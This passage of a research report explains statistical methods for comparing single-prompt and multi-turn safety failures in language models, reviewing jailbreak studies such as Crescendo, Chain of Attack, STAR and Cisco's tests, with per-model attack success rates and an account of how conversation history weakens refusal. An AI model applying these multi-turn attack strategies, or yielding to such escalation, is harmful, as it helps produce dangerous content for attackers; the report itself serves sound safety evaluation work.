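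The hazard fell at turn 3 partly because the models that failed most often had few conversations left by then, so the fall does not mean that conversations become safer as they go on. Among the conversations that began with a safe reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 89% at turn 2, so it accounted for only 41 of the 1,350 that reached turn 3 without a failure. Grok 4.3, which failed in 22%, accounted for 328. If each model had made up the same share of conversations at turn 3 as at turn 2, the hazard at turn 3 would have been about 25% instead of 16.6%. The hazard also fell within each model, perhaps because the scenarios most likely to cause a failure had already done so.

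### Conversations that end without a failure

Hazards are easy to calculate when all conversations have the same length. In many data sets the lengths vary, and a conversation that ended safely after two turns provides no evidence about turn 3. Statisticians call such a conversation censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they often handle it with the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

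The method calculates the hazard at each turn using only the conversations that reached it. Suppose a tester has 100 conversations. At turn 1, 10 fail and another 30 end safely. Of the 60 that reach turn 2, 12 fail and 18 end safely. Of the 30 that reach turn 3, 9 fail. Overall, 31 of the 100 conversations failed, but 48 of the others ended before turn 3. The hazards are 10%, 20% and 30%, so the estimated chance of getting through three turns without a failure is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, and the estimated failure rate by turn 3 is 49.6%. In general, the estimated chance of getting through turn t without a failure is the product of (1 − d/n) over all turns up to and including t, where d is the number of first failures at a turn and n is the number of conversations that reached it without an earlier failure.

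The 31% figure describes these conversations as they happened. The 49.6% figure estimates what would have happened if all of them had continued to turn 3, so it is better for comparing data sets whose conversations differ in length.

Hu and colleagues used the method on dialogues of one to ten turns, averaging about six. For their small model before training, the estimated chance of reaching the end of turn 8 without a failure was 6%, although 18% of its dialogues had no unsafe reply. If both figures use the same definition of failure, the difference is probably due to dialogues that ended early. The survival curves use a strict definition, counting any score below 2 as a failure. Under the scoring guide, a refusal that offers nothing else gets 0 or 1, so some of the failures may be curt refusals. When Hu and colleagues counted only scores below 0, which are reserved for harmful replies,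 estimated survival over ten turns rose from 4% to 9% before training and from 71% to 80% after it.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that conversations that ended had the same risk of failing later as those that continued. This is reasonable when a test stops at a fixed turn, but doubtful when users decide when to stop. People who accept a refusal may leave, while people determined to get an answer keep asking. The remaining conversations are then riskier than the ones that ended, and the estimated failure rate is too high. If users leave because a conversation is starting to go wrong, the estimated rate is too low. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that censoring can also bias models that predict when a failure will occur.

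The method also cannot measure failure beyond the length of the longest conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studied consistency rather than safety, found that half of its high-risk conversations had failed after about 4.2 rounds. For the low-risk group, it could report only "7.8+" because so many conversations had still not failed when the test ended at eight rounds.

To compare several models or conditions at once, a tester can fit a regression to the hazards. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for agents that ran for up to 20 steps, where the event was a claim that ended the run. Its regression gives each step its own baseline, so the hazard can vary from step to step, but it assumes that a difference between two conditions has the same effect on the odds at every step.

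### What repetition alone could produce

Part of the rise from 26.4% at the first turn to 71.6% over three turns is expected, because more turns give the model more chances to fail. If each turn independently had a 26.4% chance of failure, the conversation failure rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.264)^3, or about 60%.

Repetition at the first-turn rate could produce a failure rate of at most 60%, and only if every prompt is equally likely to cause a failure. Suppose instead that 26.4% of prompts always cause one and the rest never do. Repeating them three times would still give 26.4%, because repeating a prompt would never change its outcome. If half the prompts fail 50% of the time and the other half 2.7% of the time, the average is still about 26.4%, but three repetitions give 48%. Whenever prompts differ in how likely they are to cause a failure, more of the later failures occur in conversations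 that have already failed, so the result is below 60%.

In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2, about 20% of requests succeeded on a single try across most temperature settings. With 49 tries, the success rate was much higher at high temperatures than at low ones. At high temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, and 49 tries were often enough to produce a success.

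TAF-MED ran at temperature 0, so sending the first message three times in fresh conversations would probably have produced a rate not far above 26.4%. Even the 60% ceiling is below the observed 71.6%, so repetition alone can't explain at least 11 or 12 percentage points. Other possible explanations include the different wording of the later messages and the effect of the conversation before them.

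The ceiling is more informative for each model separately.

| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Ceiling for three draws | Unsafe at any turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 38.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 41.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 48.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 49.6% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 57.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 59.1% | 97.2% |
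| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 71.0% | 80.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.9% | 90.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed far more often than repetition could explain. Grok 4.3 and Llama 4 Maverick stayed just under their ceilings, so repetition could explain their failures, but the calculation does not show that it did. The eight ceilings average 57%, slightly below the pooled figure of 60%, because models differ just as prompts do.

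### Margins of error when runs repeat a scenario

Running the same scenario several times gives less information than running the same number of different scenarios, because a model that fails once with a particular simulated user will probably fail with that user again. *GYROval* (2026) credits the standard correction, called the design effect, to the statistician Leslie Kish. With m runs of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. The effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect.

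In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the risk scores of the three repeats of each pairing of character and chatbot. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.75, or 2.5, so the test's 810 conversations carry about as much information as 324 independent ones. For a failure rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error would be 4.4 percentage points instead of 2.8. Each chatbot had only 90 conversations, equivalent to about 36 independent ones if the same correlation holds within a single chatbot. A measured rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 16 points. These figures are rough because the correlation between scores may differ from the correlation between yes-or-no failures.

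Repeating the same scenarios still makes the estimate more precise, up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variance: noise in a model's answers to the same question, and differences between questions. Repeats reduce only the noise. In an example where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new scenarios reduces the variance from both sources. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

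A tester can average the repeats of each scenario and calculate the margin of error from those averages, or use a standard error that accounts for clusters of related results. On one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

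When a test of independent trials finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, or 3% for 100 independent conversations. Kaur adds that related trials provide weaker evidence, so the limit would be higher for 100 runs across ten scenarios.

Jamil and Schmitt calculated their margins of error by drawing scenarios at random from their 500, with replacement, and repeating this 5,000 times. Each time they drew a scenario, they included the conversations of all eight models. The 95% interval for the conversation failure rate runs from 70.3% to 72.8%. This interval accounts for chance in which scenarios were tested, but it is of little use for predicting a ninth model's failure rate because the same eight models were used throughout.

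The interval does not account for mistakes by the judge either. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations, settled their disagreements, and found an unsafe reply in 282. GPT-4o, the judge, flagged 264. It missed 22 of the physicians' cases and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 118 conversations, so it caught 92.2% of real failures and raised a false alarm in 3.4% of safe conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues give the measured rate as the true rate times the share of failures caught, plus the share of conversations that are safe times the false-alarm rate. If the judge made mistakes equally often in the other 3,600 conversations, solving for the true rate raises the estimate from 71.6% to about 77%, a change larger than the full width of the published interval.

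Test settings can matter even more. Jamil and Schmitt first collected replies with settings that varied between models. When they repeated the test with uniform settings, the conversation failure rate fell by 14.4 percentage points for Grok 4.3 and 15.4 for GPT-5.4, but changed by less than half a point for Claude Opus 4.6.

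## Making a fair comparison between one prompt and many turns

Repetition cannot explain all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures in TAF-MED, but the conversation may not have caused the rest, because the later messages also used different wording. Before attributing a difference in failure rates to the conversation, a tester has to match the single-prompt and multi-turn tests on the harmful goal, its difficulty, the number of attempts, the judge and the model's settings.

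### What has to match

Single-prompt and multi-turn tests need the same attack goals in the same proportions, because one kind of attack can produce most of the average gap between them. *APort Vault* (2026) measured how often attackers got AI agents to make payments they should have blocked. Across seven categories, attacks worked in 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts and 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts, roughly a 14-fold difference in the rate. One category accounted for 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes. Without that category, the rates are 0.025% and 0.053%, a difference that could be due to chance. A test with more attacks from that category would have found a larger gap.

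The attacker's goal can also change during a conversation. Suppose an attacker asks for something dangerous at turn 1 and accepts a milder version at turn 6. If the judge counts the milder answer as a success, the conversation rate will be too high, so the judge should compare every reply with the original goal.

Even when the goals match, one side can end up with easier cases. Testers sometimes build a single-prompt set from requests that models have already refused, which lowers the single-prompt failure rate. They may also keep only the conversations that worked, which raises the conversation failure rate. Both choices inflate the gap. Comparing polished single-prompt attacks with clumsy conversations can hide the gap, which may partly explain why Cisco's single prompts did better than its conversations against Nova 2 Lite.

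Extra chances usually raise the conversation rate, but they raise the single-prompt rate if a tester tries several versions of a prompt and reports the most successful one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the success rates for one attempt, many attempts and many turns as different quantities, and recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test. Otherwise a tester can choose the number that gives the most striking gap after seeing the results. The kind of attempt also matters, because ten near-copies of a prompt give an attacker fewer real chances than ten independent rewordings, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better still.

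The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of test. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two judge models grade a small DeepSeek model's replies to *MultiBreak*, a large set of scripted attack conversations. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted 83.3% of the attacks as successful, while GPT-4o-mini counted 26.6%. Using the same judge for single prompts and conversations makes the comparison fair only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. People who checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 13% of the time. For replies from GPT-4.1-mini, they agreed with Llama Guard 79% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 91% of the time. A judge whose accuracy varies this much between models may also vary in accuracy between short replies to single prompts and replies late in a conversation. A judge that reads only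 the last reply can also hide a gap between single-prompt and conversation failure rates, because it misses harm spread over several replies.

Settings include the temperature, the developer's instructions, any filters and the maximum length of a reply. If the single-prompt test includes safety instructions and the conversation test omits them, the gap between their failure rates will look too large, and the reverse will hide it. In TAF-MED, making the settings uniform was enough to change two models' rates by about 15 points. A limit on the input can also cut off the start of a long conversation, so the tester measures a shorter one than intended.

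### How much extra chances and search can explain

After a refusal, a multi-turn attacker can usually reword the message, go back a few turns or start again with a new plan, and only one of these attempts needs to succeed.

*MT-JailBench* separates this search effort from the other parts of an attack. It ran five published attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's usual settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then with at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. It also compared the verdict of each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree that the attack had worked. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

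| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 50 exchanges, three judges | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

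On average, the limit on exchanges lowers the success rate from 53.6% to 36.6%. Stricter judging alone lowers it to 23.1%, and both together lower it to 14.6%. Chain of Attack's success rate drops from 81.1% to 11.3%. Comparing that 81.1% with a single-prompt rate would mostly measure the effect of a large exchange budget and a lenient judge.

Repeating the same attack also raises its success rate substantially. Song and colleagues ran a set of attack conversations written by human testers against Llama 3.1 8B. As judged by Llama Guard, 48.8% worked on the first try and 77.5% worked at least once in ten tries. The user's messages were the same every time, so the extra 29 points came from random variation in the model's replies. *SEMA-Auto* adds that if a ten-turn attack succeeds less often than ten single prompts, the attacker would do better to send the single prompts.

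This is a strong reason not to take published gaps at face value, but it does not show that search explains all of them. *MT-JailBench* compares multi-turn attacks with one another and has no single-prompt test. Its limit on exchanges also shortens some conversations, so part of the drop may come from lost context. Crescendo barely needed the larger budget. Against GPT-4o, an older model, it succeeded on 67.3% of requests even when it was limited to 10 exchanges and three judges had to agree on each success. Much of that success must have come from either the content of its messages or the way they built on one another.

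### What the history adds

Li and colleagues tested how much their attack method, STAR, depends on the earlier dialogue. The full method succeeded on 94.0% of requests against Llama 3 8B. When they removed the earlier dialogue, so that the model received a series of separate prompts, the success rate fell by 25.5 percentage points. Removing any other single part of the method had a smaller effect.

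This is close to the comparison a tester needs, because the attacker still had several tries. It suggests that the history had a real effect, but that most of the attack's success did not depend on it, since 68.5% of the requests still succeeded without it. The effect may be smaller than 25.5 points, because some of the later prompts may have referred to messages the model could no longer see, which would have put the version without history at a disadvantage.

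Li and colleagues kept the final request fixed and varied the exchanges before it. The model complied less often when they shuffled those exchanges, which is good evidence that order matters, though a shuffled conversation also makes less sense, and the model may have reacted to that. It also complied less often when they removed exchanges or inserted a refusal, especially a late one. However, it complied more often when they kept only the last exchange than when they kept the last two, so more history did not always increase compliance.

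Conversation history can also make a model safer. In SIM-VAIL, for example, a rewritten reply improved the next one. Sometimes a model needs the history to answer well. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied everyday tasks in which an earlier step creates a hazard. In one experiment with four models, they kept the final request the same and varied whether the user had already dealt with the hazard. All four models correctly advised going ahead more often when the user had dealt with it.

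Li and colleagues also took measurements inside Llama 3 8B. A model produces long lists of numbers as it processes text, and earlier research had found a direction in these numbers associated with refusal. A high reading along that direction means the model's internal state resembles its state when it refuses. At the last layer, the reading was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third.

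Li and colleagues interpret this as a steady drift away from refusal, driven by the model's own earlier replies. But about 94% of the fall had happened by the end of the first turn, when the conversation had hardly any history. STAR does not open with the plain request, so the different wording probably accounts for most of the fall. A low reading is also not a failure in itself, since Li and colleagues point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing can produce one too.

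*ALTSTEER* (2026) tested a much milder history, placing one harmless question on a related topic, with the model's answer, before each harmful request. Its measure of the internal refusal signal fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. The two studies used different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a single ordinary exchange seems to have little effect. The content of the earlier turns probably matters more than their presence.

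### The same goals at different lengths

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) started with 2,000 harmful requests, each paired with an image. For each request, they used language models to write dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns with the same goal. They then tested 17 models on both the single prompts and the dialogues. The table shows the share of replies that the judge model labelled unsafe for four of the models, and the average across all 17.

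| Model | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 19.0% | 33.2% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 49.1% |

All 17 models, which are now old, failed more often at eight turns than on the single prompt. Almost half of the increase came by two turns, and going from four turns to six added only one point on average. Extra chances to fail are unlikely to explain the increase, because the rates count one reply per dialogue.

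The way the prompts were selected may explain some of the gap between single-prompt and multi-turn failure rates. Zhu and colleagues took part of their set from published collections and kept requests that three models had blocked. This filter favoured single prompts that models refuse, and it was not applied to the dialogues. Two of the three filtering models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, were also among the 17 tested. Gemma failed 24.2 points more often at two turns than on single prompts, well above the average rise of 14.2. But Qwen's failure rate rose by only 12.1 points, so it is hard to say how much the filter mattered.

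The dialogues also used attack tactics that the plain requests lacked, and a single prompt with the same tactics might have closed much of the gap. To keep the dialogues risky, Zhu and colleagues edited those that contained refusals. Li and colleagues' results suggest that leaving a refusal in the history would have made later compliance less likely. SafeMT therefore measures how a model continues a conversation in which the assistant has mostly cooperated, and many real conversations would not have reached that point.

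SafeMT's policy also affects the size of the gap. On health, finance and law, a reply fails if it lacks a disclaimer that it is not professional advice. A model that drops the disclaimer after a few turns will fail more often, even if its information is no more dangerous. For satire, the dialogues produced fewer failures than the single prompts.

*MultiBreak* also compares single prompts and dialogues with the same harmful goals. The dialogues succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn dialogues raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. Some of those categories probably had low single-prompt rates partly by chance, so some rise was likely even if dialogues were no more effective.

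How the dialogues were chosen is a bigger problem. Song and colleagues trained language models to write them, tested them on four other models, and added a new dialogue to the collection only if it succeeded in at least 75% of the model-judge pairings. The single prompts came from a different attack program, and Song and colleagues describe no such filter for them. The comparison may therefore favor the dialogues.

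A smaller experiment used 50 new harmful requests. Sent as plain single prompts, they succeeded 14% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 8% against both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Dialogues of two to six turns succeeded 16.8%, 20.8% and 14.8% of the time against DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen respectively. Dialogues of seven to ten turns did about as well, at 17.8%, 14.8% and 16.8%, but strayed a little further from the original goals.

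The average gap here is about seven points. This estimate is uncertain because 8% of 50 prompts is only four successes, and the dialogues still had the advantage of a trained attacker. On the main collection, the success rates for the same three models were between 68% and 83% when measured with Llama Guard. The goals were different, but the filter probably explains much of the difference.

### The same content in one message

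Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *One-Shot is Enough* that putting the content of a hostile conversation into one message can work as well as the conversation itself. If this holds generally, the content matters more than the back-and-forth, and single-prompt tests with as much content in their prompts could find many of the same failures. The comparison somewhat favors the single message, because Ha and colleagues scored it by the best of three versions.

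Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison with ordinary users. Their 195 cases each have three or four turns, and a harmless-looking request becomes risky because of something earlier in the conversation. For example, a user wants to slice tomatoes on a board that has held raw chicken. The researchers ran each case as a conversation, then again with all the user's messages and images in one request.

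Across 16 models, the share of cases handled safely was 1.2 points lower with the single request than over several turns. It rose for seven models and fell for nine. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.5 points and MiMo-V2.6-Flash lost 10.8. The seven proprietary models gained 2.1 points on average, while the six large open-weight models lost 5.2. Spreading the content over several turns therefore had no consistent effect on safety. A conversation gave a model more chances to fail, because one piece of unsafe advice at any turn failed the whole conversation, but also more chances to warn the user.

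Spreading a request over several turns can change how helpful a model is. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested requests that models tend to refuse unless the user explains a harmless purpose. Thirteen of 14 models were at least as useful when the explanation was spread over several turns as when it came in one message. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 52.5% for usefulness in conversation and 25.2% on the single message. The gain came with some loss of safety, which was smallest for the Claude models and larger for Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. Conversation may make some models more willing to help in general, including with harmful requests.

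### Whether models get worse at everything in conversation

Some safety failures may come from a general loss of ability. A model that handles long conversations badly may miss the raw chicken for the same reason it misses a detail in a programming task.

*TurnWise* gave each model the same ordinary request twice, once at the end of a conversation and once alone, and compared the two replies. The earlier turns were on related topics but contained nothing the model needed to answer the request. If the conversation made no difference, the reply given in conversation should win about half the comparisons. It won less than half for nine of the ten models, including GPT-5.2 (47.6%), GPT-5 Chat (40.2%) and Olmo 3.1 32B (34.0%). Only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation, at 53.2%. These win rates are not corrected for length, and judge models often prefer longer replies, so some of the losses could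 be due to shorter replies in conversation.

The loss can be larger when the model has to combine information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as programming problems into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The average score of 15 models fell from about 90% with the full instructions to 65%. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so extra chances to answer worked in the conversation's favour and can't explain the drop. To check the effect of rewording the instructions, they also tested all the pieces together in one message.

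The models' best runs got only slightly worse. Most of the loss came from a wider spread between good and bad runs, which could matter a good deal for safety because one bad reply is enough to fail a conversation.

Neither study measured safety, so neither can show how much of the safety gap comes from lost ability. Lost ability probably explains more of the failures with ordinary users, where the model has to notice a danger. In a hostile conversation, a confused model may give less usable instructions, which would lower the attack success rate. A tester can check for a general loss of ability by adding harmless tasks to both the single-prompt and multi-turn tests and seeing whether the answers to those tasks also get worse over many turns.

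### A test with four arms

A tester can separate most of these explanations by running every harmful goal in four ways. With five-turn conversations, the arms would be:

| Arm | What the model receives | Replies graded |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The request, once | 1 |
| Fresh attempts | The request five times, each in a new session | 5 |
| Conversation | Five turns, with the history | 5 |
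| One message | All the user's messages from the conversation, together | 1 |

The difference in failure rate between the single prompt and the fresh attempts is the effect of extra chances to fail. To measure the combined effect of the conversation's history and new content, we can compare the conversation with an equal number of fresh attempts, counting a failure at any turn or attempt.

The one-message arm helps separate the effect of content from the effect of history. The difference in failure rate between this arm and the single prompt is the effect of the extra content. To measure the effect of spreading that content over several turns, the tester should compare the one-message arm with only the last reply of the conversation, so that each side has one graded reply. This second difference includes any influence of the model's own earlier replies.

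Suppose the failure rate is 6% for the single prompt, 14% for the fresh attempts and 20% for the one message. In the conversation arm, 30% of conversations fail at some turn and 22% fail on the last reply. Extra chances account for 8 of the 24 points between 6% and 30%, and the other 16 come from the content, the history or both. The content looks more important than the history, because putting it all in one message raises the rate from 6% to 20%, and spreading it over five turns adds only two points to the failure rate on the last reply.

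To give a usable last-reply rate, the conversations have to run for all five turns, even after a failure. If the user adapts to the model's replies, the tester should run the conversations first and copy the user's messages from all of them into the single-message test. Copying only from the successful conversations would favour the single message. Even then, the single message benefits from what the user learned during the conversation, and it may refer to replies that the model has not seen.

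The fresh attempts should use the product's temperature, since at a temperature of 0 all five replies would be nearly the same. If the attacker may reword the request in the conversation, the fresh attempts should allow rewording too. The judge should get the original goal and the same policy in every arm, and people should check a sample from each arm in case the judge's error rate differs between arms.

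With ordinary users, the final request may be harmless without the history. Asking how to slice tomatoes, for example, is dangerous only if the cutting board is dirty, which the user may have mentioned earlier. Sending that request alone, whether once or repeatedly, would therefore test a different situation. The right baseline is a single message that includes the history. If a failure at any turn counts, the test should send that message in as many fresh attempts as the conversation has turns.

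Using the same goals in every arm also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each arm has 200 goals, and the model fails on 20% of them in one arm and 30% in another. If the arms use different goals, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 8.4 points. If they use the same goals, and the model fails on 14% of them in both arms, the margin falls to about 6.4 points.

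## Tests with hostile users and what they found

Conley and Chang of Cisco tested 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model the same 2,006 hostile prompts, 30,090 in total. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

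Depending on the model, attacks succeeded on 2.19% to 64.91% of single prompts and in 7.89% to 88.30% of multi-turn attempts. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
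| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

All three of Amazon's Nova models had failure rates 26 to 35 points lower in conversation than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had almost the same rate on single prompts, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of the 15 models and Grok had the highest.

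The other two Nova models, Lite and Micro, did better in conversation than on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks on them still succeeded about 30% of the time, more often than those on GPT-5.4. Single-prompt attacks on the five Claude models succeeded less than 4% of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. Multi-turn attacks on the smaller GPT-5.4 models, Mini and Nano, succeeded about 12% of the time, half the rate for the full-size model.

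Grok 4.1 Fast's results also depended heavily on whether it used reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Customers can turn this setting on or off. With reasoning on, the multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-prompt rate fell by about ten points. Cisco used the same prompts and test software in both cases, so the setting is the most likely cause of the drop. Reasoning may affect other models differently, but a published failure rate for Grok 4.1 Fast is of little use without the setting.

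Cisco's attackers used five strategies, but their success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all the models, the strategies' success rates ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%. Within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

### Weaknesses in the Cisco comparison

Cisco's two tests used different kinds of attack, and the Nova results suggest that this mattered a lot. If each conversation had opened with the same prompt as the single-turn test, and a failure at any turn had counted, conversations could have failed less often than single prompts only by chance. The difference in attacks could also have widened the gap for Gemini 3 Pro. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative rather than causal.

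Tests that match single prompts and conversations more closely have found smaller gaps. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tried the same attacks in both formats on models that are now old. On average, 21.0% succeeded as single prompts and 24.1% as conversations, a gap of about three points. Song and colleagues found a gap of about seven points in their small experiment with new requests. An attacker who adapts, as Cisco's did, may do better than either test suggests, so some of Cisco's larger gaps could be real.

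A small average gap can also hide large differences between models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus in the 2024 study, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% worked only as single prompts. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and some worked only as single prompts. A developer who tests only one format can miss many failures, and the format that misses more varies by model.

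Cisco's margins of error are too narrow because they treat every attack as independent. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate has a margin of about 3.9 points, but it would be about 8.6 points if attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together. The true margin is probably between the two. The largest gaps, including the effect of Grok's reasoning setting, are still far too big to be due to chance. However, the six models with multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53% are too close to rank from this study.

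The multi-turn figures are also consistent with a wide range of failure rates per conversation. If every conversation had the average of 4.8 attacks, between 8% and 38% of Nova 2 Lite's conversations contained at least one successful attack. For GPT-5.4, the range is from about 25% to 100%.

The failures counted vary widely in seriousness, and a reply with profanity counts as much as practical help with a crime. Among types of content, single prompts succeeded most often at obtaining hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. Multi-turn attacks succeeded in 46 of 75 attempts about murder but only 2 of 54 about bomb threats. Most categories had about five attempts per model, so these figures are weak evidence about any one model. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them, and they treat the labels' reliability as outside the scope of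 their study.

The rates also don't estimate real-world prevalence, as Conley and Chang acknowledge, because Cisco chose difficult prompts and left out the products' own filters.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that if no model can withstand repeated attacks, companies need protection outside the model, and it says the findings will inform its product. High failure rates across all models help sell such protection. This is a good reason to want an independent replication, but it doesn't show that any of the figures are wrong. Cisco also reported the Nova reversals prominently, even though they complicate the message that conversations are more dangerous than single prompts.

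### Eight open-weight models

Six months earlier, Cisco had published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a similar study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight models and also ran conversations that averaged five to ten turns. All eight models failed more often in the conversations than on the single prompts.

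| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% |

Cisco summarizes this as a 2-fold to 10-fold increase. The table gives a slightly smaller range, from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Phi-4.

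The judging is a serious weakness. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, both played the attacker and decided whether the attack had succeeded. Chang and colleagues say this made the assessment objective, but they report no human check of the verdicts and acknowledge in a disclaimer that these may include false positives and negatives. The choice of judge could matter a lot, since one model's rate differed by more than 50 points between the two judges Song and colleagues used.

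The number of conversations is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 across all models, or about 62 per model. But they also say they tried five strategies on each of 96 harmful goals, which makes 480 conversations for a single model. So 499 is probably the number per model, which would be large enough to make chance a minor concern.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect the developers' priorities, with Meta, Alibaba and Mistral putting capability first and leaving safety to whoever deploys the model, and Google putting more weight on safety. They inferred these priorities largely from the companies' own technical reports. Gemma's small gap could also be due to its size. It was by far the smallest of the eight models, and a very small model may lose track of a complicated conversation or give answers too poor to count as a successful attack. Gemma also did worse than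 four of the other models on single prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a stronger focus on safety.

The open-weight average of 64% isn't directly comparable with the closed models' multi-turn average of about 28%, because the 2025 study counted conversations in which the attacker reached the goal, while the 2026 study counted individual attacks. Counting by conversation would probably raise the closed models' average, so these figures can't establish how much safer closed models are, or whether they are safer at all.

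### Conversations of 51 turns

Most attacks in published tests end within about ten turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) let a simulated hostile user continue for much longer. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, for medical advice that should come from a professional and for information about building weapons. The simulated user pursued the same goal throughout without any special jailbreak technique, and the conversation continued after a failure.

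Salmani and Lewis report 101 turns for their longest conversations because they count the user's messages and the model's replies separately. By the usual count, which treats a message and its reply as one turn, the short conversations had six turns and the long ones had 51.

For the short conversations, they generated two versions of every reply and follow-up message, then continued from each. This produced a tree with 2,048 paths, and they built ten trees for each model and request. The number of paths grows too quickly for this to work at 51 turns, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 separate paths for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the judge, Llama Guard 4, labelled unsafe at three points.

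| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medical | 10% | 54% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b, weapons | 0% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 0% | 57% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 0% | 39% | 56% |
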